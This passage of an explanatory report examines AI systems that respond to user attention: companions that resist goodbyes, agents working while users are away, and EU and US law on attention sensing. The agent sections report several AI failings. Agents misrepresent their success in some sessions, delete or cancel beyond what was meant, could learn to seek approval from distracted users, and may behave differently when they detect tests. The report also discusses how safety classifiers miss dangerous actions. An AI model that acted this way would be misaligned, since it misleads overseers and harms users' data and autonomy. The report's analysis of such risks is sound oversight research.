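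The test can also class replies that most people would welcome as manipulative. Klenk counts it as manipulation when a politician uses sound arguments only because they win votes. By the same logic, a companion that gave excellent advice would be manipulative if the advice had been selected only for engagement. Parents who turn bedtime into a game also count as manipulators, as does the gaze-reactive tutor that said "I'm over here, you know," because the remark gave students no reason to look back. Klenk accepts such results because he thinks manipulation is often permissible, though he acknowledges that the test may label too much generative AI as manipulative. But if manipulation is often permissible, finding it doesn't settle whether a system serves its user.

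### Endorsement on reflection

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has freely decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. The friend seems to have supported her autonomy, though an honest way of helping would have been better. Cases like this suggest judging an influence by whether the person would approve of it if they understood how it worked and had time to think.

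The test suits people who make plans against their own impulses. Someone who asks a focus coach at 9 a.m. to interrupt any browsing at 3 p.m. may be annoyed when it does. The earlier request should usually count for more because the person made it while thinking about a goal and not tempted by a video. Kleinberg and colleagues' model of online platforms is based on a similar split between impulse and reflection.

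But a system's influence can shape how users judge that influence. People in Sabour and colleagues' experiment, for example, rated the manipulative advisers as helpful. Someone who has spent a year with a possessive companion may sincerely approve of its possessiveness. Asking people before they start avoids some of this problem, although new users can't know how they will feel after a year. A company that guesses what its users would endorse has an incentive to guess in its own favor. The test is most reliable when the company explains what the system will do, asks users instead of guessing, and accepts a refusal.

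### Whose goal the adaptation serves

It is often easier to find out what a company tried to improve than what a user would think on reflection. Company records can show which measures the company used to choose between two versions of a product, and whether those measures included only the user's gains and losses, as the alert calculation by Horvitz and colleagues did.

But a good goal doesn't excuse every method. An exercise app might tell a user that skipping today's run would break its heart, purely because its makers want the user to be healthy. The app would pass this test and still manipulate the user. The same issue arises with nudges, small changes in how a choice is presented that are meant to steer people toward better decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, showing that a nudge benefits people doesn't settle whether it wrongfully manipulates them.

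Many products serve both the user's goals and the company's. A language app makes money from the same daily habit that teaches its users Spanish, so most of its reminders help both the company and the learner. These goals conflict when a learner knows enough Spanish for a holiday and wants to stop. At that point, an app that gives priority to the learner's goal makes its reminders easy to pause instead of sending sadder ones.

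### Does attention itself deserve protection?

These tests treat attention mainly as a way to influence people's decisions. Some philosophers think attention needs protection of its own, either because losing control of it does so much damage or because it is so central to a person's mind.

One argument from business ethics objects to social media that companies have made addictive on three grounds. Addiction harms people by taking time from sleep, work and friends. It also insults them, because the platform learns from each person's behavior how to keep that person using it, which a cigarette can't do. Finally, it exploits them, because the company profits from a vulnerability while treating their interests as irrelevant. Social media also has large benefits, but companies could provide most of them without the addictive features. Similarly, AI companions can provide company without trying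 to stop users from leaving. The argument applies less clearly to users who aren't addicted, and estimates of how many people are addicted vary widely and sometimes rely on self-reports.

Castro and Pham (2020), in *Is the Attention Economy Noxious?*, criticize the whole market in which people pay for online services with their attention and companies sell that attention to advertisers. They use a framework from the philosopher Debra Satz, who judges markets by four things:

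- harm to individuals
- harm to society
- whether participants are poorly placed to make rational choices, as young children are
- whether the market exploits urgent needs

A market can be unacceptable if it does badly enough on any one of these four criteria, and Castro and Pham argue that the attention economy does badly on all of them. Their evidence of harm to individuals relies on surveys of young people and on a rise in mental health problems that began as smartphones spread. They accept that social media may benefit older adults. Even if they are right about the market, it doesn't follow that every product in it wrongs its users by responding to attention.

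Aylsworth and Castro's *Is There a Duty to Be a Digital Minimalist?* argues that people have an obligation to protect their own autonomy, which smartphones can threaten. A digital minimalist uses technology deliberately, in ways that don't conflict with their own ends. On its own, this duty could leave tired users to defend themselves against professional designers. Their *On the Duty to Be an Attention Ecologist* (2022) adds a duty to others, and a later chapter, *The Duty to Promote Digital Minimalism in Others II* (2024), considers whether governments may enforce that duty. The answer depends on whether it resembles a duty of kindness, which the law leaves to conscience, or a duty not to violate someone's rights.

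A right to attention would put the duty on whoever interferes with a person's attention. One argument for this right is that people have a right against significant interference with their bodies that they haven't agreed to. The reasons for that right, such as control over one's own life, apply equally to the mind, so people also have a right against similar interference with their minds. That right has to cover attention, because attention is central to perceiving, remembering and acting.

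The right has limits. People can waive it, as a basketball player does by agreeing to take free throws in front of a hostile crowd, and an emergency can override it, as when an ambulance siren disturbs someone reading in a park. Trivial distractions don't violate it at all. These limits make the right hard to apply to a companion that answers a user's goodbye with another question. The user chose to install the app, and one extra question is a small interference, but the user has also just explicitly withdrawn their attention. The right is a stronger objection to a companion that does this every night than to one that does it once.

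Fortney (2025), in *The Attention Economy and the Right to Attention*, draws on Buddhist texts to argue that people have more than a right to direct their attention. A broader right might cover how years of use affect a person's ability to concentrate, an effect that can't be seen by examining any single notification.

### Signals people can't help giving

People choose whether to type a goodbye or close the window silently, but they don't choose the size of their pupils, which Zhang's attention-aware chatbot would measure, or most of the small eye movements that Selim and colleagues used to detect disagreement.

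Involuntary signals are harder to withhold than deliberate ones. Someone who wants to hide their boredom from a chatbot can write polite replies, but they can't control how their pupils react. The only reliable way to hide it is to switch off the sensor, which may also disable features they want.

The timing matters even more, because a bodily signal may reveal fading interest before the person has decided to act on it. If the chatbot responds with a curiosity hook, the person never says goodbye, so the chatbot has no stated wish to override. The hidden-influence test is most convincing here, because a user who looked back over the conversation would see an interesting remark but no sign of what had triggered it.

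People also can't correct a conclusion they never see. When a chatbot misunderstands a sentence, the user can explain what they meant. But some people with ADHD stare fixedly when they concentrate, and if a chatbot mistakes this for boredom, they will notice only that the conversation has become livelier for no apparent reason.

Friends read each other's faces without asking permission, so a signal isn't off limits just because it is involuntary. But a person can usually see that a friend is watching them, and the friend doesn't record their pupils five times a minute or compare them with a million other people's. Some involuntary signals are also valuable because they reveal problems the person can't report, such as a driver falling asleep. A system should use involuntary signals only if the person has agreed in advance to the specific purpose. A driver who turns on drowsiness warnings has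 not agreed to let the car's voice assistant tell more interesting stories whenever their eyes wander.

The boundary between voluntary and involuntary signals isn't sharp. People can control how fast they type and how long their replies are, but they rarely do so with an audience in mind. If a company timed a hook to a slight slowing in someone's typing, it would raise nearly all the same concerns as tracking their attention with a camera.

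### The case for responding to attention

A teacher who sees blank faces and carries on with the same explanation is a bad teacher. Good friends notice when someone has stopped listening, and change the subject or ask what is wrong. Much of this influence is neither conscious nor strictly rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the view of the philosopher Shlomo Cohen, who counts calming someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation goes well as manipulation, and concludes that manipulation is "not even typically bad." Software that ignored attention completely would be a worse tutor and less interesting to talk to, and would keep interrupting people at the wrong moment.

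Adults may also want software to hold their attention, or to remind them to return to something they often abandon, such as piano practice. Readers pay for novels whose chapters end on cliffhangers, and few people think a playwright wrongs an audience by making it cry. Some people may enjoy a companion that begs them to stay, as others enjoy a tragic love story. Banning such companions would imply that lawmakers know better than these users what is good for them, which many people reasonably find insulting.

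People who struggle to direct their attention may have the most to gain. A well-timed prompt could determine whether someone who regularly loses an afternoon to distraction finishes a job, while someone who concentrates easily might find the same prompt irritating. A general ban on using attention signals would therefore do the most harm to the people who most need the help. The size of that harm is still unclear, since the classroom trial of Guru found no reported memory benefit for the students whose minds wandered most.

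Defenders can add that a system has to respond somehow, and every possible reply to a goodbye affects whether the person stays, so a rule against influence would be impossible to follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defense of nudges with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to shove a rival out the door.

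These arguments make a convincing case against banning all attention-conditioned behavior, but they are a much weaker defense of an AI companion that resists a goodbye. A friend who begs someone to stay also has to get up in the morning, and will lose the friendship by begging every night. A chatbot doesn't get tired, and its maker can test hundreds of wordings to see which is hardest to refuse. A novelist's cliffhanger is different too, because it isn't triggered by signs that a particular reader is about to put the book down.

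The paternalism objection is also much weaker here, because a user who says goodbye has already decided to leave. A rule requiring software to accept that decision protects it instead of replacing it with the government's. Users could still ask for a clingy companion or a focus coach that nags them.

### Six cases

The table applies the tests to six systems. A pass means that the behavior is acceptable under that test.

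| Behavior | Hidden influence | Weakness in reasoning | Indifference to reasons | Endorsement on reflection | Whose goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tutor repeats a question when a student drifts | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| A companion pleads when the user says goodbye | Pass, because the pressure is obvious | Fail | Fail | Fail for most users | Fail |
| A language app warns that a streak is about to end | Pass | Fail if it plays on fear of loss | Fail if clicks decided the wording | Pass for keen learners | Mixed |
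| A focus coach nags at the user's request | Pass | Fail if it uses guilt | Fail if only results decided the method | Pass | Pass |
| A companion checks on a distressed user who goes silent | Pass | Pass if the question is plain | Pass if the risk explains the message | Pass for most users | Depends on what follows |
| An assistant shortens its answer for a distracted user | Pass unless it hides something important | Pass unless it hides something important | Pass if clarity decided the cut | Pass if the full answer is easy to get | Pass if the cut saves the user time |

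The tutor's question passes all five tests, while four of them count against the pleading companion. The test for hidden influence does not, which is a good reason not to rely on disclosure alone.

The streak reminder and the focus coach show why the method can't settle everything. Both might send the same message, "You're about to lose your 40-day streak," and both rely on the user's dislike of losing. But the coach's user asked for this pressure to help them do something they had already chosen. That should count in the coach's favor, because the usual objection to exploiting a weakness is that it leads people away from their own judgment. The language learner asked for lessons and got the streak along with them. Letting learners choose between a plain reminder and a streak warning would make the two cases more alike.

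Shortening an answer for a distracted user is usually harmless, but it can remove information they need. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together may get a brief yes, without the exception that applies to them. They can't object to the omission because they don't know about it. An assistant can reduce this risk by cutting background before it cuts warnings and by saying that it has left something out.

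The hardest case is a user who writes that they can't see the point of anything and then stops replying. They may have fallen asleep or be in danger, and a needless message does far less harm than a missed emergency, so an AI companion can reasonably send "Are you still there? I'm worried about you." The same message would be an attempt to re-engage the user if they had only wandered off during a chat about films. If the user replies that they are safe and going to bed, the companion can give them the number of a crisis line, say good night and stop. Asking what they are thinking about instead would use the safety check to restart the conversation.

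## What should an AI agent change when its user looks away?

A user who is watching an agent can notice a mistake and interrupt, so the user's attention is a form of oversight. When the user looks away, the agent may be halfway through sending an email or deleting a folder, with nobody there to stop it. The agent therefore has a reason to respond to the user's absence other than winning back their attention.

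An agent can't tell from an idle keyboard whether its user has knowingly left it to work. One user may have gone to lunch because the agent is doing the job, and hope to find it finished. Another may think the agent stopped an hour ago, or may never have realized that it could send emails.

OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator had a "watch mode" for sensitive sites such as email. According to the *Operator System Card* (2025), the agent paused on these sites when the user became inactive or left the page, and the user could resume the work on returning. *Introducing Operator* explains that close supervision lets users catch mistakes directly. Before release, OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 typical tasks and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication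 reminder with the wrong date.

Anthropic has done more for users who want to leave an agent working unattended. Its coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval before every command and file change, so people couldn't start a large task and walk away, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out. In auto mode, a second model checks potentially dangerous actions instead. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who runs three or four such sessions at once and checks in when he needs to. He goes back to reviewing each step for work that touches other teams, where a mistake would do more harm.

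### How closely people supervise agents

People give an agent more freedom as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Someone who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt, whereas someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong.

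In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied a correction or missing technical information, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The agent also stopped on its own to ask questions, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

Judging by these figures, experienced users seem to monitor the agent, but the figures don't measure what users missed. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to walk away. By early January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, and users probably left the screen during many of those. Anthropic counted interruptions but didn't measure whether anyone was watching. The data also come from a single coding product, and Claude itself classified the reasons for stopping.

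Users approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an approval rate of 93%, and the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most requests concern safe, routine commands, so a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they do think about some requests. But people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of care.

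A controlled study gives a better idea of how often people catch dangerous commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and had the vendor replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, and the testers caught only six that it missed, so adding their review would have raised the total to 943.

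Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers also had none of their own files at risk, and developers working on their own code might check more carefully. Still, the results are a reason not to treat a person's presence at the screen as a safeguard. Watch mode can detect that a page is open and that the user is active, but not whether they are reading.

### Timing, reporting and permission

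An agent can use an attention signal to choose when to interrupt, how to report its work or which actions to take. The first use is the most familiar, and the interruption experiments showed that waiting for a break between tasks reduces people's errors and stress. For example, an agent with a question about a file name can wait to ask until the user stops typing.

Reporting should also depend on attention. A user who watched the whole job needs no summary, but one who was away for an hour does, and it should begin with any actions they can't undo. That user relies on the summary to learn what happened, and agents don't always report accurately. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. At that rate, someone who runs ten sessions a day would get a badly misleading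 report about once every five days. Software should therefore compile the list of deleted files and sent messages from its own logs, and leave the agent to explain them.

Letting attention affect which actions an agent takes is much riskier than letting it affect timing and reporting. One possible rule is that attention may affect timing and reporting but never expand what the agent may do. An agent that would ask a watching user before deleting a folder must also ask an absent one. It may still do less when the user is away, as Operator did in watch mode.

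The rule makes sense because a user who looks away hasn't answered any question the agent might have asked. If anything, the user's absence is a reason for more care, since a mistake will go unnoticed for longer. Users also learn what to expect from an agent by watching it. If it takes more liberties when they leave, a week of careful observation will mislead them about what it does alone.

The rule also has drawbacks. An agent that stops at its first question can waste a night, and the user may then approve the request without reading it. Waiting can also cost money. Suppose an agent notices at 3 a.m. that a server it rented is costing $50 an hour for no purpose. Shutting the server down might destroy data, but leaving it on until the user wakes at 9 a.m. will cost $300.

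Users can avoid much of this problem by giving permission in advance. Someone who turns on auto mode before lunch has given an instruction that applies whether they leave or stay. Someone who rents a server can set a spending limit. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose an agent's autonomy deliberately instead of treating it as an inevitable result of greater capability. Developers would give up that choice if they let autonomy rise whenever a sensor stopped detecting the user.

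No user can foresee every problem, so the rule will occasionally cost someone $300. But it should rarely stop an agent if it applies mainly to actions that can't be undone. Anthropic reports that, by Claude's estimate, only 0.8% of agents' actions on its public API appear irreversible. The occasional loss is worth accepting to protect users who have no idea what the agent is doing.

### Deleting a folder while the user is out

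Suppose Maya asks an agent to tidy her laptop and goes out for an hour. The agent finds a folder of recorded interviews that looks like a copy of another folder, but it needs her permission to delete the folder permanently. It is 95% sure the folder is a copy. If it deletes the folder and is wrong, Maya will have to spend 40 hours repeating the interviews. The agent still has half an hour of other tidying to do, and Maya would need one minute to answer a question.

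| What the agent does | What Maya finds when she returns | Expected cost to her |
|---|---|---|
| Stops and waits | A question, and half an hour of tidying still to do | 31 minutes |
| Finishes the other work and asks later | A tidy laptop and a question | 1 minute |
| Moves the folder to a holding area and asks later | A tidy laptop, a question and a folder she can restore in five minutes | About 1¼ minutes |
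| Deletes the folder | A finished job, with a 5% chance that the interviews are gone | 2 hours |

A 5% chance of losing 40 hours of work is an expected loss of two hours. Asking later takes one minute, so deleting would save time on average only if the agent were wrong less than once in 2,400 times.

Moving the folder is better than leaving it only if another part of the job needs it out of the way. Moving files within a full disk frees no space, and another program may look for them in the old location. Uploading them to an online drive would free space, but it would put private interviews somewhere Maya hadn't chosen.

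The user's absence delays her answer but doesn't change the 5% risk or the 40 hours at stake. If waiting for her held up a full day of work, deletion would be the better choice on expected hours, since waiting would lose eight hours and deleting would lose an average of two (5% of 40). The arithmetic alone therefore doesn't justify a rule of always waiting for her answer.

The better justification is that the agent's 95% estimate may be badly wrong. In one case Anthropic describes, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program's code). The agent tried to delete branches on a remote server, although the user may have meant only those on their own machine. Another user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. In both cases the agent interpreted a vague request plausibly,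 but a confidence estimate based on that interpretation would have been too high.

Maya's approval of a similar deletion yesterday wouldn't be enough to authorize this one either. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that auto mode had wrongly allowed and found that the checking model had usually recognized the danger but had read too much into something the user had said or approved earlier. Treating silence as approval when a countdown ends is the same mistake, since Maya can't refuse a request she hasn't seen.

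When an agent runs with no user to ask, auto mode ends the run after blocking three actions in a row or 20 in total. This is frustrating if the job was nearly done, but it leaves the decision with a person.

### A yes from someone who isn't reading

Now suppose Maya is at her desk, talking on the phone. The agent asks whether it may delete the folder, and she clicks yes to dismiss the prompt. Although the agent didn't expand its own permissions, Maya hasn't really made a decision.

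The rule should therefore let an agent time a request for when its user can judge it best, but not for when the user is most likely to agree. These can be very different times. Yahoo! JAPAN judged the timing of its notifications by how many people clicked, which counts a hurried yes as a success.

Training could teach an agent to request approval when users are too busy to object, even if no one intended it. This could happen if a developer rewarded the agent for finished tasks and counted every approval as valid. The published approval rates can't show whether it does happen, because they don't include what users were paying attention to when they clicked.

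In Maya's case, the agent should hold the question until she finishes the call, then tell her how many files it would delete and whether another copy exists. If she still answers too quickly to have read that, it can move the folder to a holding area for a day before deleting it. The rule allows this because the attention signal makes the agent more careful. Asking fewer routine questions would also help, since the testers caught fewer dangerous commands as they received more requests.

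### Behaving the same when nobody is watching

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, has principles relevant to an unwatched agent. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models should use judgment where instructions run out while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a requirement that the model "treat the side effects of its actions as real" unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. The model must also not treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision already made. That would rule out deleting Maya's folder because she would probably agree.

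The requirement about side effects concerns tests, not users who look away, but a model that followed it would have no reason to be careful only when it expected someone to check. Mowshowitz objects that the wording should cover all of an action's effects, not just side effects. He also notes that the new version lets users override the principle of controlling side effects. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

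Requiring an agent to behave identically whether or not its user is watching would prohibit watch mode, in which the agent stops when its user leaves. A better standard is that an agent should never be less careful because nobody is watching. Developers will find it hard to verify that a model meets this standard, because models often recognize that they are being tested and occasionally change their behavior in response (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*).

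## When is it legal to measure a user's attention?

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A school therefore may not use emotion-recognition software to find out whether students are interested in a lesson, though a car may still warn a driver who is nodding off. The Act has no separate category for attention, so the legality of measuring it depends on what the software senses, what it infers and who has to use it.

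### What the ban covers

The ban applies only if someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system that infers emotions in a workplace or an educational institution, and neither exception applies. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) add the condition that the system must infer emotions from biometric data. The article doesn't mention biometric data, but the Commission takes this condition from the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system so that the ban matches the Act's other rules on emotion recognition.

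Biometric data here means personal data that comes from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioral characteristics. The Commission counts eye tracking, heartbeat, EEG and typing rhythm as biometric data, whether or not they could identify anyone. This covers the eye-tracking and EEG data that Zhang's attention-aware chatbot would collect, but not the words a person types.

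Both exceptions are narrow. The medical exception covers certified medical devices used in therapy, but not software that monitors stress or burnout. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, but not property. An employer may measure workers' boredom only if a lapse in concentration would endanger someone, such as when a worker operates dangerous machinery. Even then, the employer may not use the data to judge the worker's performance.

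The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the ban means. A company that wrongly assumes its system is legal risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### The Commission's examples

The guidelines apply the ban to situations close to the ones that attention-aware systems create.

| Situation | Banned? | Reason |
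|---|---|---|
| A school uses emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention | Yes | It infers emotions in education |
| A school tracks where students look during an online exam | No | The software finds the gaze point but infers no emotion |
| The same exam software also detects anxiety | Yes | It now infers an emotion |
| Someone chooses to learn a language with an app that reads emotions | No | No school is involved |
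| A school requires its students to use that app | Yes | The school's authority brings the app under the ban |
| Software infers emotions from written text | No | Text is not biometric data |
| Software detects a professional driver's fatigue | No | Fatigue is a physical state |
| A call center tracks its employees' anger by voice | Yes | It infers emotions at work |
| A call center tracks its customers' anger by voice | No | The ban protects workers and students, not customers |

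The two exam examples can involve the same camera and the same eye movements, and differ only in what the software infers from them. This makes the ban hard to enforce from outside, since an inspector who sees a webcam pointed at a student can't tell what the software is inferring.

Schools may also track a student's gaze to catch cheating, even though a false accusation could do more damage than a false report of boredom. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) put exam-monitoring software in the Act's high-risk category, which is legal but closely regulated. Kupiec, in *Teaching without emotions*, would go further and apply the ban when exam software uses gaze to attribute an intention to a student, such as a "likely intent to glance off-screen".

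### Is attention an emotion?

Attention concerns what the mind is focused on, whereas emotion concerns how a person feels. A bored student, for example, can still follow every word of a lecture. The Act's examples of emotions include happiness, anger, embarrassment and amusement, but not attention.

The Commission's first example leaves open whether the ban covers all measurement of attention, because it describes a school that uses *emotion recognition* to infer attention. On a narrow reading, the ban covers only systems that infer attention from emotions, for instance by treating a frown as frustration. *Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices in Education*, from the EU's online platform for adult learning, EPALE, describes the banned practice as assessing attention and motivation through the recognition of emotions. Under this reading, a detector that estimated only whether a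 student was paying attention to the page would be legal.

Other evidence favors a broader reading. The Commission wants regulators to interpret emotion broadly, and its guidelines list monitoring learners' attention as a use of emotion recognition. They also call interest an emotion, and the Commission's 2026 draft treats boredom as one. Germany's regulator goes furthest. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* gives two examples of banned emotion recognition, and one is "An AI system that monitors the attention of students and/or teachers", with no mention of feelings.

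The narrow reading fits the text of the Act better, and the exam example shows that the Commission doesn't regard all gaze tracking as emotion recognition. But a school that buys an attention detector usually wants to know who is bored or interested, and a label such as "disengaged" mixes attention with feeling. Until a court rules, a company selling one to European schools should assume the ban applies. The desk light that Züger and colleagues tested in offices is a much easier case, because it used mouse and keyboard activity to infer that a worker was busy, which is not a feeling.

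### What remains unclear

*Red Lines under EU AI Act*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, identifies several other doubts about the ban, including whether it covers inferring intentions. The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system covers software that infers emotions or intentions, but the ban mentions only emotions. This matters for measuring attention because a system that infers a user is about to leave is inferring an intention. The Dutch data-protection authority and Kupiec think the ban covers both. The Commission agrees in one passage of its guidelines, but it never explains what an intention is.

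It is also unclear how the ban applies to fatigue, which the Act treats as a physical state. A student's drooping eyelids may mean tiredness or boredom, and only inferring boredom could bring the software under the ban. A supplier could relabel its "boredom" score as "fatigue" without changing the software. The Commission has rejected a similar excuse, that a system detects an angry attitude rather than anger, but it hasn't drawn a clear line between tiredness and boredom.

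The think tank also asks whether the ban covers products, such as meeting transcribers, that infer emotions only as a secondary function. The Commission's exam example suggests it does, since adding anxiety detection to a legal eye tracker makes the tracker illegal.

The most serious doubt is about the definition of biometric data. The EU's data-protection law has a narrower definition, which covers only data that allows or confirms a person's unique identification. The Commission applies the broader definition to the ban, but a recital in the AI Act's explanatory introduction says the term should be interpreted in light of data-protection law. If the Court of Justice adopted the narrower definition, many attention detectors would fall outside the ban, because an eye tracker can measure where someone is looking without identifying them.

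Better technology probably won't make the ban obsolete. Because the Act cites the poor reliability of emotion recognition, some critics argue that the ban would lose its justification once detectors improved. Kupiec answers that its main purpose is to limit the power of schools and employers over people who can't easily refuse. An accurate detector might even increase that power, because a student could no longer dismiss its reports as mistakes.

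### Permitted systems still have duties

Emotion recognition outside work and education is generally legal, but the Act classes it as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems have to document how the systems work, manage their risks and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that the European Union adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The law also added bans on sexual imagery to Article 5 but left the ban on emotion recognition unchanged.

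Since 2 August 2026, as originally scheduled, a business that uses emotion recognition has had to inform the people exposed to it, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. The notice must come no later than the first exposure. In more detailed guidelines, the European Commission (2026) gives the example of a message before a computer game warning players that the game records their faces to capture their emotions.

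Under the AI Act, this notice doesn't have to explain why the system reads emotions, so an app could announce that it does so without mentioning that it uses the results to keep people playing. But data-protection law separately requires the company to disclose its purposes. The Commission also warns that giving notice doesn't make an otherwise unlawful system legal.

The draft guidelines on high-risk systems help to show where the category begins:

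- A smartwatch that uses heart rate to tell its owner they are bored is high-risk, even if nobody else sees the result.
- A system that studies players' faces and gaze to improve a game is also high-risk if it infers excitement or frustration.
- A text-based companion isn't automatically high-risk, but it may become so if it infers emotions during voice or video calls.
- A camera that detects a driver losing focus through drowsiness or sudden illness is not an emotion recognition system.

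The game example is relevant to training on attention because it covers measurements that developers use to improve a product, as well as those they use to change it during play. The draft also leaves most everyday learning software out of the high-risk category for education, including tools that track students' engagement and report it to teachers, provided they don't help decide grades. A tool that measures engagement by counting completed exercises can therefore avoid both that category and the ban, but it would be illegal if it read students' faces for signs of interest instead.

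### Consent and purpose

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, covers any attention signal linked to an identifiable person, including a goodbye in a chat log. A company needs a legal ground to use such data. Consent is one, but the person must give it freely and for a specific purpose, and must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. A school would struggle to rely on consent, because students may fear the consequences of refusing.

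The company also has to state its purpose when it collects the data, and can't later reuse the data for an incompatible purpose. Suppose a tutoring app turns on a webcam so it can pause when the student leaves. If the developer later wanted to use the recordings to train a model that holds people's attention, it would need a separate justification.

The GDPR defines biometric data narrowly, so its special protection for such data usually doesn't cover software that measures gaze without identifying anyone. It also specially protects health data, so a system that used eye movements to guess that someone had ADHD would face stricter rules than one that only guessed they were distracted.

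The GDPR can stop a company from inferring emotions even from data that has no special protection. In 2022, Hungary's data-protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken the law by using AI to analyze the emotions of customers and employees from their voices, and ordered it to stop. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority treated the recordings as ordinary personal data.

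Personal data must also be accurate enough for its purpose. Kupiec argues that emotion recognition will rarely meet this standard because nobody can check a claim about another person's inner feelings. Attention detectors face a similar problem. Most alarms were false on two datasets in the benchmark by Bodonhelyi and colleagues, so a log of them would consist mostly of false statements about students. A tutor that acts on an estimate for a few seconds and then deletes it has a better defense than a school that stores attention scores all year.

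### American biometric and neural-data laws

In the United States, the most relevant laws are state laws, many of which focus on identification. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires private companies to give written notice and get a written release before they collect fingerprints, voiceprints, scans of the retina or iris, or scans of face geometry. People can sue companies that don't comply.

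Illinois's biometric privacy law doesn't list gaze direction among the identifiers it covers. But webcam eye trackers often map the face to find the eyes, and a user could argue that this map is a scan of face geometry, which the law does cover. The company could answer that the map can't identify anyone, a defense some courts have accepted.

In 2024, Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data, meaning measurements of activity in the nervous system. Colorado protects this data only when a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify people. California's law has no such condition, so it would cover the EEG readings from Zhang's headset if a large enough company collected them. California gives people the right to limit some uses of the data, which is weaker than requiring their consent first.

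Eye tracking is harder to classify under the California law, which covers the nerves outside the brain but excludes anything a company infers from non-neural information. For ordinary gaze tracking, the company has a better argument than the user, because its camera photographs the eye and doesn't record from a nerve. The user could still argue that measuring the pupil measures nerve activity, since nerves control the pupil's size.

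### A tutor at school, a tutor at home and a companion

In the earlier example, a student looks away from an algebra problem for thirty seconds while an AI tutor waits. If a European school requires the tutor, the software is probably allowed to detect that the student's face has left the camera's view and pause the lesson, because the AI Act doesn't treat detecting a simple movement, such as a turn of the head, as emotion recognition. If the software infers from the student's face that they have lost interest, the school breaks the ban on emotion recognition. If it infers only that they are distracted, whether this is legal depends on whether attention counts as an emotion.

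This uncertainty could keep useful tutors out of schools. The biology tutor Guru, for example, used eye tracking to decide when to help students, not to grade them. Kupiec thinks the ban applies only where the system's conclusions can affect a learner's legal or practical situation, which might allow such a tutor. The Commission makes a similar allowance for role-play exercises, such as actor training, but the Act's text contains no general exception for private feedback. A safer design would ask the student a question after a long pause and use the typed answer to decide what to do next.

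The ban does not apply when a student chooses the tutor and uses it at home. If the tutor reads emotions from the student's face, the company must still give notice and, from December 2027, meet the high-risk duties. But if a teacher assigns the same tutor as homework, the ban applies even when the student uses it at home.

The ban doesn't protect someone who loses interest while talking to a companion, because no school or employer is involved. A companion that watches the user's face for boredom has the same duties as the tutor at home. Most text companions don't need a camera, though, since they can use silence, short replies and goodbyes, which aren't biometric data. If a user slowly types "ok", inferring boredom from the typing speed is emotion recognition under the AI Act, but inferring it from the word isn't, although the user has the same reason to object to both.

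A user's goodbye therefore falls outside the AI Act's emotion rules and the state laws on biometric and neural data, even though it is the signal a chatbot can read most reliably. The GDPR still requires a legal ground and a stated purpose for using it. Any other legal limits have to come from rules on how the companion responds, such as the EU's ban on manipulation.

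## Which laws limit the use of attention signals to prolong engagement?

Few laws in force would clearly stop an AI companion from pressing adults to stay after they say goodbye. The European Union bans manipulation by AI only when significant harm is likely, and most American laws on AI companions restrict engagement tactics only for children. In 2026, however, lawmakers in both places turned to chatbot design, and a few of their rules deal directly with users trying to leave.

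### The AI Act's bans on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act protects adults as well as children. To show that a company has broken it, a regulator has to establish four things:

1. The AI system uses a subliminal technique, or one that is purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
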